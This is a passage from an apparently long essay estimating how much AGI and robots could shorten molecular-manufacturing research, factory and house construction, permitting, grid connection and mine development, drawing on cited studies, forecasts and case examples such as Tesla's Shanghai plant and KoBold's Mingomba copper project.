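| 20 | 4.6 months | 1.7 years | 20 years | 7.8 weeks |
| 35 | 8 months | 2.9 years | 35 years | 4.5 weeks |
| 50 | 11.5 months | 4.2 years | 50 years | 3.1 weeks |

A month per step is about right for a round of protein design that succeeds the first time. CBN's history suggests that steps take longer with microscopes. Nearly seven years after the company announced the project, its papers describe roughly five new operations on silicon, or more than a year for each. This estimate is crude, because the work overlapped and CBN may not have published everything. Much of the time also went on tasks that AI could speed up, such as designing the tools.

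If each step would take people a year, AI would have to make the steps about seven times shorter to finish 20 in under three years, and about 17 times shorter to finish 50. This is possible if people spend 95% of the year thinking, planning and waiting for each other. But if the experiments alone take three months, even instant thinking would make a step only four times shorter, by the same 1/s limit that applies to any research project.

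Real steps would vary in length, and the longest ones would take up most of the time. Suppose that, of 30 steps, 15 take a week, ten take a month and five take a year because they involve building a new kind of instrument. The whole chain takes 6.1 years, and the five long steps account for more than four fifths of it. Even if AI made the other 25 steps instantaneous, the total would still be five years. To finish in three years without speeding up the shorter steps, AI would have to cut the time to build each new instrument from a year to about four and a half months.

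It could instead start building instruments before anyone needs them. If the five long steps could run in two batches, the total would fall to 3.1 years, and if all five could start at once, it would fall to 2.1. People rarely do this because building the wrong instrument is expensive. A rich AI company might be willing to build twenty and discard fifteen. But this works only for instruments whose purpose is clear in advance, which rules out, for example, a microscope for diagnosing a fault that hasn't appeared yet.

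Failed attempts also add time. If an attempt takes a month and one in four succeeds, each step takes four months on average, and 20 steps take 6.7 years. Trying ten different designs at once would give each step a 94% chance of success in the first month and cut the total to about 21 months. That assumes the designs fail for unrelated reasons. If they all rest on the same mistaken belief about a surface, they will all fail together.

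On these assumptions, three years is achievable if most steps resemble protein experiments and engineers can foresee which instruments they will need. A few surprises that each take a year to understand would push the total past five years, which would no longer count as quick.

### How soon after AGI?

In the most optimistic forecasts, the path to molecular manufacturing is mostly a thinking problem. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently powerful AI wouldn't need its own industry to begin, because existing biology laboratories could make crude molecular machines, which would then make better ones. In a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, see the engineering as mainly a cognitive challenge, and don't expect the testing to take very long.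 Another supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, suggests that such an AI could combine many tests in one experiment and work out the complicated results by thinking, or build devices that do the experiments faster.

This view assumes that simulation and reasoning can predict nearly everything that matters, leaving experiments to settle a few remaining questions. Yudkowsky's best evidence is protein folding. He says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he heard this less after AlphaFold. AlphaFold is a good reason not to call a prediction problem hopeless, but it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. CBN's papers report about 740 attempts at mechanosynthesis, and the underlying data aren't public. A superintelligence would probably learn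 more from 740 examples than people can, but these examples cover only a handful of reactions on one material.

In discussing a proposed artificial blood cell, Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that a first idea for a very novel and complex design is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere", but they argue that a thousand designs can fail as long as one works. This is a good argument that someone will eventually succeed, but a weaker one that they will succeed quickly, because finding the design that works may take many rounds of building and testing.

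titotal expects molecular manufacturing to take at least another 60 years at the 2023 pace of research, if it happens at all. The reasons are mostly practical. People have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out what ruined the last experiment, so an AI that can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute can't practise chemistry the same way. A huge automated laboratory might overcome this, but someone would have to build it first. titotal also doubts that biological machines would help with the later stages. A soft, wobbling protein might hold a reactive tool less well than a computer-controlled microscope does, and it wouldn't stop two tools from sticking to each other.

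titotal assumes that machine learning will speed up some calculations, but that the approximations used in simulation will stay too inaccurate to replace experiments. The 60-year figure doesn't include AGI. titotal mostly analyses AI over about a decade without an intelligence explosion, and calls anything about very advanced AGI a guess. One reader replied that a patient AI could easily wait weeks for a simulation. Another replied that AGI could apply almost unlimited labour to theory and might produce much better approximations. Both replies weaken the point about slow calculations, but neither patience nor better approximations would make a sample quicker to prepare.

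In 2022, Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 20–70% chance of being possible in principle and a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. About three percentage points of the 4–5% came from scenarios in which transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives first. He got those three points by multiplying a 16% chance of such AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that it would then follow before 2040.

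The 16% now looks low. If transformative AI were certain to arrive before 2040, Snodin's other two numbers would give a 20% chance of nanotechnology by then. An earlier arrival would also leave more time before 2040, so the 40% should probably rise too. Snodin stressed that his guesses were unstable. He thought AI could bring surprisingly fast progress by modelling molecules better, and that the stiff machines of later generations might be easier to model than the soft ones that come first. If so, simulation would help least in the early stages.

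Cotra's forecast of a year or two is much shorter. Even two years would allow an average of only about five weeks per step for 20 serial steps, or about two weeks per step for 50. She doesn't list the steps, but for her forecast to hold, simulation would have to replace most of the slow experiments, or the AI workers would have to find a path with few of them. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she agreed that much of the wider disagreement about AI comes from different views of how much AGI would speed up science and manufacturing.

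### Before or after robot factories?

In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill again put molecular manufacturing after robot factories. This order makes sense if simulation leaves a lot of experimental work to do, because robot factories could supply the laboratories. Engineers also already have working robots and factories to improve, but no working molecular factory.

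Simpler technology, such as the small semi-biological machines Cotra describes, could plausibly come before a robot economy, because protein design needs little new equipment and biology laboratories already exist. These machines wouldn't necessarily lead straight to Drexler's factory, which needs stiff materials that proteins can't provide.

Even the microscope route might not have to wait for robot factories. If we assume a low-temperature microscope costs two million dollars, a thousand would cost two billion, which a large AI company could afford. Existing suppliers would need time to make that many, but they wouldn't need an industry that doubles every year. Robot factories would matter more if the path requires a long series of new instruments that each take several prototypes to get right, because a faster workshop would then shorten the steps that take up most of the schedule.

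## What slows construction, and what can automation change?

Robot factories and new laboratories need buildings, but the construction industry has not become more productive in half a century. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) found that the average American construction worker produced about 40% less in 2020 than in 1970. They measured output as inflation-adjusted value added, which is the value of the finished work minus the cost of materials and bought-in services. In manufacturing, by contrast, output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

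The measured fall in construction productivity depends heavily on how it is adjusted for inflation. Since 1970, the official price index for construction has risen about 2.1 percentage points a year faster than prices in general. When Goolsbee and Syverson use the general index instead, construction nearly keeps up with the rest of the economy. The fall is therefore real only if customers have been paying more for much the same buildings. *Five Decades of Decline* (Yeh, 2025) reports an estimate that unrecorded quality improvements have hidden at most half a percentage point of growth a year. Correcting for them would make productivity roughly flat, still far behind other industries.

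Counting houses measures productivity without price data. Goolsbee and Syverson found that builders finished 2.63 single-family houses per worker a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. The houses got bigger, but floor area built per worker still grew by only about 0.5% a year. According to Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, 100 square feet of house took 85 hours of work to build in 1962 and takes about 86.5 now.

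### Why hasn't construction improved?

Capital per worker has grown slightly faster in construction than in the economy as a whole, so a shortage of equipment doesn't explain why construction is slow. Economists disagree about how much of the slowness comes from regulation and how much from the work itself.

D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, blame local land-use controls for the stagnation. They show that the number of homes built per worker was stagnant from 1900 to 1940, boomed after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970, around the time these controls tightened. In their account, large developments became harder to get approved, so builders took on smaller projects and stayed small. A small builder gains little from inventing a better method, because it can use the method on only a few houses. The Cato Institute's summary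 of the research, published under the same title, adds that manufacturers spend at least ten times as large a share of their revenue on research and development as construction companies do.

Potter accepts that regulation raises costs but thinks the main problem is the nature of the work. He points out that construction costs have risen at least as fast as inflation since records began around 1900, and that other countries have had similar trouble. Goolsbee and Syverson report that construction productivity fell in 16 of 29 countries between 1996 and 2019. Those countries have very different planning laws.

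Both explanations are probably partly right, but regulation seems unlikely to account for most of the gap with manufacturing. NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* reports an estimate by D'Amico and colleagues that homebuilding would be about 60% more productive with larger firms, assuming that half of the link between firm size and productivity is causal. That would roughly undo the fall in homebuilding productivity since 1970, but it is small compared with manufacturing's ninefold rise. To close the rest of the gap, builders would have to change how they work, which AGI and robots might help them do.

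### Why do building sites resist machines?

A machine in a car plant does the same thing to every car, in a building designed around it. A machine on a building site has to move around, and the wall it passed yesterday may have scaffolding in front of it today. Sites differ in shape, slope and soil, and the United States has about 20,000 authorities that issue building permits, each with its own requirements. Potter also notes that Americans buy about 15 million cars a year but only about a million new single-family houses, so a builder has far fewer identical products to spread the cost of a machine over.

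Materials vary too. Monumental, a company that makes bricklaying robots, had trained its vision software on red and other lightly coloured bricks. A few weeks before one job, it learned that the customer had chosen pitch-black bricks, which the software couldn't recognise, so it had to retrain the software (Wessling, 2026, *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction*). An AGI could probably have recognised a black brick without special training, so greater intelligence can solve this sort of problem.

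It is less clear how much AGI would help when trades delay each other. A site may have a dozen or more subcontractors, such as electricians, plumbers and roofers, each depending on the others to finish on time. Monumental's chief executive points out that his robots, however good, can't lay bricks that haven't been delivered. An AI manager could foresee many of these delays, but only if every subcontractor reported its progress honestly and followed the plan.

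At Potter's 86.5 hours per 100 square feet, a house of 2,647 square feet takes about 2,290 hours of labour. Ten people working 40-hour weeks could supply that in less than six weeks, but a new American house typically takes more than six months to build. Six weeks is too optimistic because ten people couldn't all work usefully at every stage, but the gap suggests that houses spend most of their construction time waiting for the next crew, delivery or inspection. Better scheduling could remove some of that waiting without robots.

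Each task is also a small part of the total cost. *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025) breaks down the cost of a typical new house of that size, using replies from 41 builders. The outer wall finish, which may be brick, accounts for 5.7% of the construction cost. According to Potter, labour is about half the cost of building a house. If labour is also half the cost of the outer wall finish, a robot that did this work for free would save about $12,200, or less than 2% of the house's $665,000 sale price.

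| Work that robots do for free | Share of construction cost, with materials | Saving if half of it is labour |
|---|---|---|
| Outer wall finish | 5.7% | 2.9%, or $12,200 |
| Drywall (interior wall panels) | 3.3% | 1.6%, or $7,000 |
| Painting | 2.6% | 1.3%, or $5,600 |
| Excavation and foundations | 10.0% | 5.0%, or $21,500 |
| Framing, including the roof structure | 16.6% | 8.3%, or $35,500 |
| All five | 38.2% | 19.1%, or $81,800 |
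| Everything | 100% | 50%, or $214,100 |

A company that develops a robot for one task has to recover the cost of developing and building it from a saving of a few per cent. A general-purpose robot could spread its development cost over the whole 50%. Beyond that, construction gets cheaper only if materials do. Potter doubts that they can get much cheaper, because lumber, drywall and concrete already come from large, efficient factories, but he isn't considering a world in which robots also run the mines, forests and cement works.

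### What have builders tried?

Inventors have been patenting bricklaying machines since 1899. *Where Are the Robotic Bricklayers?*, an earlier essay by Potter, explains why such a repetitive job has been so hard to mechanise. A bricklayer sets each brick on wet mortar, whose consistency changes when it is moved or shaken and varies between batches. The bricklayer also has to keep checking that the wall is level and correcting small errors before they add up. A nail gun is much simpler because a person decides where the nail goes, and a slightly crooked nail still holds.

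At its best, SAM, a robot used on commercial sites since 2015, lays bricks about five times faster than a person. But it can't turn corners or finish the mortar joints, so masons must work alongside it, and on short walls it has little or no speed advantage over them. Hadrian X, an Australian truck-mounted machine with a long boom, uses glue instead of mortar. RIBA Journal gives its average speed as 174 blocks an hour, equivalent to 800 ordinary bricks, while a person typically lays up to 500 bricks a day. People still load the blocks and fit the metal ties that hold the wall to the rest of the house.

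Hadrian's speed hasn't made it a commercial success. FBR (2026), the company that makes it, reported revenue of only about 550,000 Australian dollars for the second half of 2025. Most of this came from selling trucks it had in stock and development work for Samsung Heavy Industries, a shipbuilder. After nearly twenty years of developing the machine, FBR is moving away from a business centred on it.

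Monumental's approach is cheaper. It uses three small robots, one to lay bricks and two to fetch bricks and mortar. The parts cost about $25,000, according to Fortune's *Bricklaying robotics startup Monumental emerges from stealth with $25 million venture capital* (2024), though a mason still had to smooth the joints and fit the ties. The company's chief executive told Wessling that only about 10% of its technology is specific to laying bricks and that the rest would help a robot do other jobs on a building site. If so, the second task should be much easier to automate than the first. But he also said construction robotics as a whole is still limited to small pilot projects.

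3D printing automates more of the structure by squeezing out concrete in layers to form the walls. The Texas company ICON and the homebuilder Lennar used this method in a development of 100 houses near Austin. The walls of each house took about three weeks to print. Crews still built the foundations and roofs in the usual way and installed the wiring, plumbing and interiors. Framing, including the roof, accounts for only 16.6% of the cost of a conventional house, so even printing the walls for free wouldn't make the house dramatically cheaper.

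Other robots help with interiors. Layout robots drive across bare concrete and print the floor plan on it to show workers where the walls and pipes go. This can prevent expensive mistakes, but workers still have to build the walls. Canvas developed robots that finish drywall by filling and smoothing the joints between panels. Oshkosh, which makes heavy vehicles, acquired Canvas's core technology at the start of 2026. Monumental's chief executive says that finishing work has attracted even less interest from robotics companies than bricklaying.

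Builders have also tried moving work into factories. Katerra, a California company founded in 2015, planned to design buildings, make their parts in its own factories and assemble them on site. It raised around two billion dollars, but that wasn't enough to make the approach work, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2021 after delays and cost overruns. Katerra had tried to create new products, factories, software and a construction business all at once, so its failure doesn't show that each of these was a bad idea.

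Building houses in factories adds its own costs. A factory has to divide the house into pieces that fit on a truck, strengthen them for the journey, and add connectors to join them at the site. Because the pieces are bulky, Potter says, a factory can usually serve only customers within about a day's drive. That limits the number of houses over which it can spread the cost of its machines. Eye on Housing's *Custom Home Building Share Rises in 2025* reports that builders assembled just 3% of new American single-family homes from factory-made modules or panels. AGI with robots would reduce the labour in both methods, so it might not favour factories, since robots that work well outdoors could build on site.

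Autonomous earthmoving has advanced furthest. Digging requires less precision than fitting a window, and a company can add sensors and software to an ordinary excavator. Bedrock Robotics has begun to deploy excavators without operators. It recently raised $270 million, while Gravis Robotics raised $200 million and TerraFirma $115 million. These sums reflect investors' hopes and don't measure how much earth the machines move in an hour or how often a person has to intervene.

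### What could AGI shorten on a large project?

Factories and data centres are a better test than houses, because an automated economy would need a lot of them and their owners would pay for speed. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an estimate of how fast such an economy could grow, gives one to two years as the construction time for most factories. Its rough guess is that robot crews working around the clock could reduce this to three to six months.

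The work divides into seven stages. Some overlap, and they respond differently to better thinking and more labour.

| Stage | What AGI alone could shorten | What robots could also shorten | What neither could shorten much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawings, calculations and checks that pipes and beams don't clash | Surveying the site and drilling test holes | The owner's decisions about what to build |
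| Permits | Writing applications and answering questions | Very little | Notice periods, hearings and votes |
| Equipment orders | Finding other suppliers, or designs that use standard parts | Making the equipment and expanding the factories that make it | Slow steps in manufacture, such as drying a transformer's insulation |
| Groundwork | Planning the digging and deliveries | Digging and driving piles day and night | Hardening of foundations and settling of soft ground |
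| Structure | Coordinating crews and cranes | Lifting, welding and bolting | Storms, and hardening wherever the next step needs a strong base |
| Fitting-out | Keeping the trades out of each other's way | Installing pipes, cables and machines | Crowding in small rooms, and drying of coatings |
| Commissioning | Finding the causes of faults | Replacing faulty parts | Heating furnaces slowly and running long tests |

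The effect on the whole project depends on which stages hold up the others. Suppose a factory's owner orders the equipment as soon as the design is finished, and fitting-out can't start until both the equipment and the building are ready. Building work usually takes one to two years, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives delivery times of up to a year or more for specialised equipment. The durations below are assumptions chosen to fit these figures.

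| Months | Today | AGI alone | AGI with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Permits | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Groundwork | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Structure | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Equipment delivery, alongside permits and building | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Fitting-out | 5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Commissioning | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole project | 27 | 19 | 11 |

With AGI alone, the building would be ready after 11.5 months, but the equipment wouldn't arrive until month 13, so instant permits would save no time. With robots, the equipment arrives in month seven and the building isn't ready until the middle of month nine, so faster permits would help. Cutting permitting from five months to one would shorten the project from 11 months to 9.5, at which point it would again be waiting for equipment.

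In this example, AGI alone saves eight months, five of them in design. An owner who builds the same factory repeatedly saves those five months only once, because later factories can reuse most of the drawings. Robots save another eight months, partly by building the factory faster and partly by manufacturing its equipment faster. If robots worked only on the building site, the equipment would still take 12 months to arrive, and the project would take 15.5 months.

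Equipment can take a long time to arrive even when it is quick to make. Manufacturers can build a large power transformer in about three months, but buyers may wait years because many orders are ahead of theirs. AGI could get some extra capacity from existing factories by running them better. Beyond that, ending the queue would require more transformer factories, which need equipment and buildings of their own.

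### How fast could a building go up?

Some steps depend on chemistry and heat, so extra workers can't speed them up. Concrete, for example, hardens as cement reacts with water. Engineers usually specify its strength after 28 days, and ordinary concrete reaches roughly two thirds of that in the first week. Builders rarely wait that long, because a floor needs much less strength to carry a few workers than to carry its final load. Special mixes can be strong enough for the next step within a day or so, and factories use steam to harden concrete parts overnight. The minimum wait for concrete is therefore a matter of days per pour, and a steel frame on a simple foundation needs few successive pours.

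Furnaces take longer. Builders often line them with concrete that resists extreme heat, then warm the lining slowly to drive out the water. If they heat it too quickly, the water turns to steam inside and can blow the lining apart. Drying can take a few days to a couple of weeks, depending on the lining's thickness. Coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for making steel, take even longer. Their silica bricks expand as they warm, so operators typically take two to three months to heat a new set to working temperature.

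Chip factories face a different delay after the building is finished, because engineers have to run some slow experiments one after another. A silicon wafer takes about three months to pass through all the steps of an advanced process, so engineers wait that long to see the full result of a change. They can test many changes at once and examine wafers partway through, but three complete rounds of finding and fixing faults would still take about nine months.

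Designers can avoid many of these delays. Soft clay under a heavy building may take months or years to settle, but piles can carry the weight to firmer ground. Steelmakers can use electric furnaces, which don't need coke. AGI would be good at finding such alternatives, though some cost more. A factory that depends on a particular furnace or chip process can't avoid every delay.

Existing projects show how much faster construction could go without AGI. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build. That figure probably counts only working days, so the total would be nearly eight months. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and began trial production that October. The company had already built the same car in California and had simplified the production line for Shanghai. The site was flat and open, Chinese contractors could supply large crews,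 and the city government made the project a priority, so approvals and a power supply came quickly.

Tesla's factory near Berlin took more than twice as long as the one in Shanghai. Tesla started clearing the site in February 2020 and delivered the first cars about 25 months later, in March 2022. It built much of the plant under provisional permits, at its own risk, while the authorities considered objections about water and the environment, and it received final approval only that month. The pandemic and changes to the plans also caused delays, so permits don't explain the whole difference. Still, the same company used similar technology at both sites, which suggests that Shanghai's speed owed a lot to local conditions.

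In early 2020, China built a hospital with about 1,000 beds in Wuhan in ten days. Thousands of people worked in shifts around the clock, joining factory-made rooms on a concrete base, and the emergency removed most of the usual approvals. The hospital was a temporary two-storey building, far simpler than a chip factory, but it shows that enough workers and ready-made parts can cut months of ordinary building to days.

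In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days. It moved into an empty factory, so most of the groundwork and structure was already in place, and it brought in gas turbines so that it could start before the grid could supply enough power. An economy that doubled its number of data centres every year couldn't rely on this method for long, because it would soon run out of empty factories.

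In all these cases, people shortened the project mainly by doing more tasks in parallel, working longer hours and arranging the work so that it didn't have to wait for permission or a grid connection. AGI could organise projects this way far more often than people do now. A country can't put thousands of workers on every site at the same time, but robots could supply the crews.

### Permits and grid connection

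AGI could prepare a building application in minutes and check it against every local rule. Officials could use AI to review it just as quickly. But if only applicants have AI, delays might get longer, because applications would be easier to produce and officials could receive more than they can read. Neither use of AI would shorten the period the law gives neighbours to object, or make a council meet sooner.

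New building methods also often have to wait for the building code to change. American model codes usually change every three to five years, and states then take more time to adopt them. Potter says rules allowing tall buildings made from large timber components took more than a decade to enter the model code. A fire test lasts only a few hours, so most of that time went on preparing evidence, persuading people and waiting for the next revision. AGI could prepare the evidence sooner. Potter suggests codes that specify how well a building must perform, not how to build it. Under such codes, an AI-designed method could qualify without waiting for its own rule.

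Authorities can issue permits much faster when they want to, as Shanghai and Wuhan show. They might do so for AI companies that promise jobs or military strength. They might also become stricter if the public came to dislike the companies or if construction grew noisier and more frequent. Permit delays are very hard to forecast because they depend on what people want, which AGI could change in either direction.

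Large factories and data centres also need a connection to the electricity grid. The grid operator first simulates whether the new customer would overload any lines, then works out what to upgrade. Crews then install transformers and may have to build a substation or a new line. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied to connect about five years earlier, compared with less than two years for those that opened in the early 2000s. In 2024, the utility in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, warned that some big new data centres might wait up to seven years for a connection.

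AI could greatly shorten grid connection studies. Each result depends on which other projects go ahead, so when one applicant withdraws, the grid operator may have to repeat the calculations for the rest. Software that could do this overnight would remove months of waiting. But a new line also needs land from many owners, and there is a separate wait for transformers. Robots could string the cables and expand the transformer factories, but landowners would still have to agree to the route.

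A company can avoid some of this by making its own electricity, as xAI did. Gas turbines can run almost anywhere with a fuel supply, but they need air-pollution permits, and the makers of large ones also have long waiting lists. Factories already mass-produce solar panels and batteries, so a company could install them quickly if it had enough land. Connecting to the grid might not delay a project in a sunny desert with few neighbours, but in a crowded city it could take longer than all the other stages combined.

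## What slows mining, and what can automation change?

Transformers and power lines need copper, and a copper mine usually takes much longer to open than a factory takes to build. Manalo (2023), an analyst at S&P Global, which sells mining data, studied 127 metal mines that opened between 2002 and 2023. On average, the mines started producing 15.7 years after geologists discovered the deposit. The quickest took six years and the slowest 32.

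### From discovery to metal

Geologists look for ore by mapping rocks, analysing soil and measuring slight changes in the ground's magnetism, gravity or conductivity. These surveys only suggest where ore might be. To check, a crew has to drill, pull up cylinders of rock and send them to a laboratory. If the first holes look good, the crew drills many more to learn how far the ore extends and how rich it is. Engineers then do a feasibility study to work out how to mine the deposit and whether that would make money. The company applies for permits, raises the money and builds the mine.

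Once the mine opens, crews drill holes in the rock, blast it and load the pieces onto trucks. At a typical copper mine, a plant crushes the ore, grinds it to powder and mixes it with water. Air bubbles then carry the copper minerals to the surface. A smelter turns these minerals into impure copper, and electrolysis purifies the metal over a week or two.

Turning ore into metal takes weeks, and nearly all the delay comes before the mine opens. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) reports that for 34 copper mines, discovery, exploration and studies took 12.4 years on average, the decision to build took another 1.4, and construction took 2.4.

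These averages include both work and waiting, and the waits at some mines were long. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, including 12 between the end of its feasibility studies and its first output, because it kept changing owners and struggled to raise money. The Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia finished its feasibility study in 2011 but didn't open until 2018, partly because of delays in securing funds, according to Manalo (2024). A rich AI company that needed the metal could remove most delays of this kind. The six-year mine shows that drilling, studies, permits and construction can all be done in that time, at least for an easy deposit.

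Permits are harder to speed up. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) reports that they can take seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Canada and Australia, which also have high environmental standards. That suggests American procedures add at least five years. AGI could write the environmental studies in days, but much of the delay comes from people who oppose the mine. Geologists discovered the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995, on land that Native American tribes consider sacred. The proposed mine passed its main federal environmental review in March 2026, but it still lacks state permits and might not open until the mid-2030s (Manalo, 2026). In Ecuador, the government revoked the Loma Larga gold project's environmental licence four months after granting it, because local people feared for their water. A better design might have reduced the risk to the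 water, but it couldn't have made them trust the company.

Weak government can also block mines. S&P Global (2026) reports that illegal informal mining is holding up about $7 billion of copper projects in Peru. It concludes that the country's greatest challenge is institutional capacity rather than geology.

S&P's studies also show lead times rising sharply. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives an average of 17.8 years for mines that opened in 2020–24, nearly three times the average for those that opened in the 1990s. Part of this rise probably comes from which mines S&P includes. The 2026 study covers only deposits discovered since 1990, so a mine in it that opened in 1998 can't have taken more than eight years. The 2024 study allows a fairer comparison, because it includes deposits discovered in the 1980s and starts with mines that opened later. Its average rises from 12.7 years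 for mines that opened in 2005–09 to 17.9 for those in 2020–23.

National averages depend even more on which mines are included. The three American mines among the 127 took 13 years on average. Bonakdarpour and colleagues get almost 29 years by adding ten mines that haven't opened and assuming that those without a start date will open in 2030. The National Mining Association, which represents American mining companies, supported their study.

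Those ten unopened projects contain more than a trillion dollars' worth of metal. Known American deposits hold about 275 million tonnes of copper, roughly 12 years of the world's mine output. If demand for copper suddenly rose sharply, miners could therefore start with deposits that geologists found long ago, so the wait for the first extra metal would depend mainly on permits and construction.

### Can AI find ore faster?

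In the longer term, the world will need new deposits, and finding them has become expensive. Contrary Research's *KoBold Metals*, a profile from an investment firm, reports that more than 99% of exploration projects never become mines. It also reports that the industry spends three times as much on exploration as it did 30 years ago and makes 60% fewer discoveries, so each discovery costs about 7.5 times as much.

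KoBold Metals hopes to raise the rate of discovery 20-fold, according to Mining for Zambia's *KoBold Metals' Work at Mingomba* (2023). *Digging for Green Tech* explains that the company trains models on satellite images, soil analyses, academic papers and handwritten field reports to map where a given metal is likely to be. Teams then collect data at promising sites, and further models choose where to drill. Collecting the data is still manual work. A photograph in National Geographic's *Electric cars are powered by rare metals. Can AI help find them* shows workers carrying bags of soil across a Zambian wetland.

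KoBold's main success is at Mingomba, a copper deposit in northern Zambia. Jef Caers of Stanford University, who helped develop the method used to plan the drilling, describes the work in *The Mingomba High-Grade Copper Discovery*. Geologists first proposed several explanations of how the ore had formed and where ancient faults ran. Software turned these into tens of thousands of possible models of the deposit, and a planning program chose the sequence of holes that would reduce the uncertainty most. A hole drilled where all the models predict thick ore adds little information, but one drilled where half predict ore and half predict barren rock could rule out half the models. Fifteen such ideal holes would narrow 30,000 models down to about one, though real holes are less decisive. Caers says about eight months of drilling was enough to map the richest part with confidence.

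AI's contribution is less clear. It didn't discover Mingomba, although Semafor's *AI-driven copper mine in Zambia breaks ground* (2026) says it helped find a "previously unknown" deposit on the site. Companies had been drilling nearby since the 1950s. In October 2020, about two years before KoBold arrived, Mining Weekly's *Lubambe Copper advancing new Zambian copper mine* (2020) reported 135 million tonnes of ore there, containing 3.65% copper. According to Mining Technology, people already claimed that this was the richest large undeveloped copper deposit in the world when KoBold bought its majority stake. AI probably helped KoBold understand the richest part with fewer holes, but nobody drilled the same deposit in the usual grid pattern for comparison, so there is no good estimate of the time it saved.

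The rest of the project will take much longer than the drilling. KoBold began the project in late 2022, broke ground in 2026 and expects its first copper in the early 2030s (KoBold Metals, *Breaking Ground at Mingomba*). It is already hurrying, having started construction before finishing the engineering studies (*KoBold starts work on $2.3B Zambia copper mine*). But the ore lies about 1,700 metres down, and at 70 metres a month, a fairly typical pace for digging a deep shaft, reaching it would take about two years. The area also has some of the wettest underground mines in the world, and KoBold has never built a mine before (Engineering News, *KoBold starts work on Zambian copper mine*). Halving the eight months of drilling would have saved four months of a project that will probably last eight years or more.

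### How automated are mines?

Automation has gone furthest in hauling. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026. GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025 Industry Research* (2025) counted 3,832 a year earlier. Nearly all the growth was in China, where the number rose from 2,090 to 3,843. The rest of the world added 99, an increase of about 6%. Both counts include trucks that are ready for automation but may still have drivers.

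Automated equipment is still a small part of the mining industry. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports that 4.2% of mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders are autonomous, automation-ready or remotely operated, up from less than 1% in 2020. Mining companies typically claim productivity gains of 10% to 30% from automation.

Most of the gain from driverless trucks comes from longer hours, because they don't stop for meals or shift changes. If those stops took two hours of a 12-hour shift, removing them would add 20% to a truck's working time. Rio Tinto reported that its autonomous trucks each worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than trucks with drivers, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. If those tasks make up half the cost of running a pit, the saving is about 7.5% of the total. Once a truck works nearly all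 day, smarter software can't add many more hours.

Rio Tinto also runs driverless trains on about 1,700 kilometres of track in Western Australia, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. These trains are relatively easy to automate because they follow fixed tracks across land with few people.

The Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia has one of the most advanced truck fleets. In May 2025, it put 100 electric trucks without cabs into service, each able to carry 90 tonnes at up to 50 kilometres an hour, according to China Daily's *Electric trucks make mining safer in China* (2025). Machines swap each truck's battery in about five minutes. Mining Technology reports that the mine used to need around 300 trucks and 1,200 drivers. At four drivers per truck, the new fleet could replace at least 400 drivers.

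The mine's director told China Daily (2025) that the trucks work at 120% of the efficiency of manual operation. But the full fleet had started only days earlier, and Mining Technology gives the same figure for the autonomous trucks the mine was using in 2024, so it probably doesn't measure how well 100 trucks work together. It also took five years of trials to get this far. The battery stations complete more than 98% of swaps successfully, but if each of the 100 trucks needed five swaps a day, up to ten a day could still fail.

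Older mines can convert their existing trucks to drive themselves. The Bagdad copper mine in Arizona converted a fleet of 33, according to Pitts (2026). Mixed fleets are harder to automate. Krishnan describes a site where Komatsu's software drives the Komatsu trucks while people still drive the Caterpillar ones, because the two systems aren't compatible. AGI could probably write software for both, if the manufacturers allowed it.

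### What happened at Syama

Underground mines are harder to automate because the tunnels are narrow, satellite navigation doesn't work and the machines must dig into heaps of broken rock. In 2018, the Australian company Resolute Mining was completing an underground gold mine at Syama in Mali, which it called the world's first purpose-built, fully automated underground gold mine. Mining Weekly's *Automated Syama underground offering opportunities* put planned output at about 300,000 ounces a year. Resolute expected to produce gold for $746 an ounce, according to Engineering News' *Resolute’s updated study reduces Syama underground mining costs*. Its chief executive thought automation would cut mining costs by 30% and might raise throughput by another 30–40%, according to *Resolute sees major cost savings at Syama*.

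Automation went better for drilling than for loading. Mining Magazine's *Syama's automation surge* reported that automated drills were boring 21% more metres by February 2020. The project director described the automatic digging system as about 70% effective, up from 40% when it started. When it failed, an operator could load the ore by remote control. Blasted rock ranges from dust to boulders, so every scoop is different. A more capable AI might have learnt to handle this variation much sooner.

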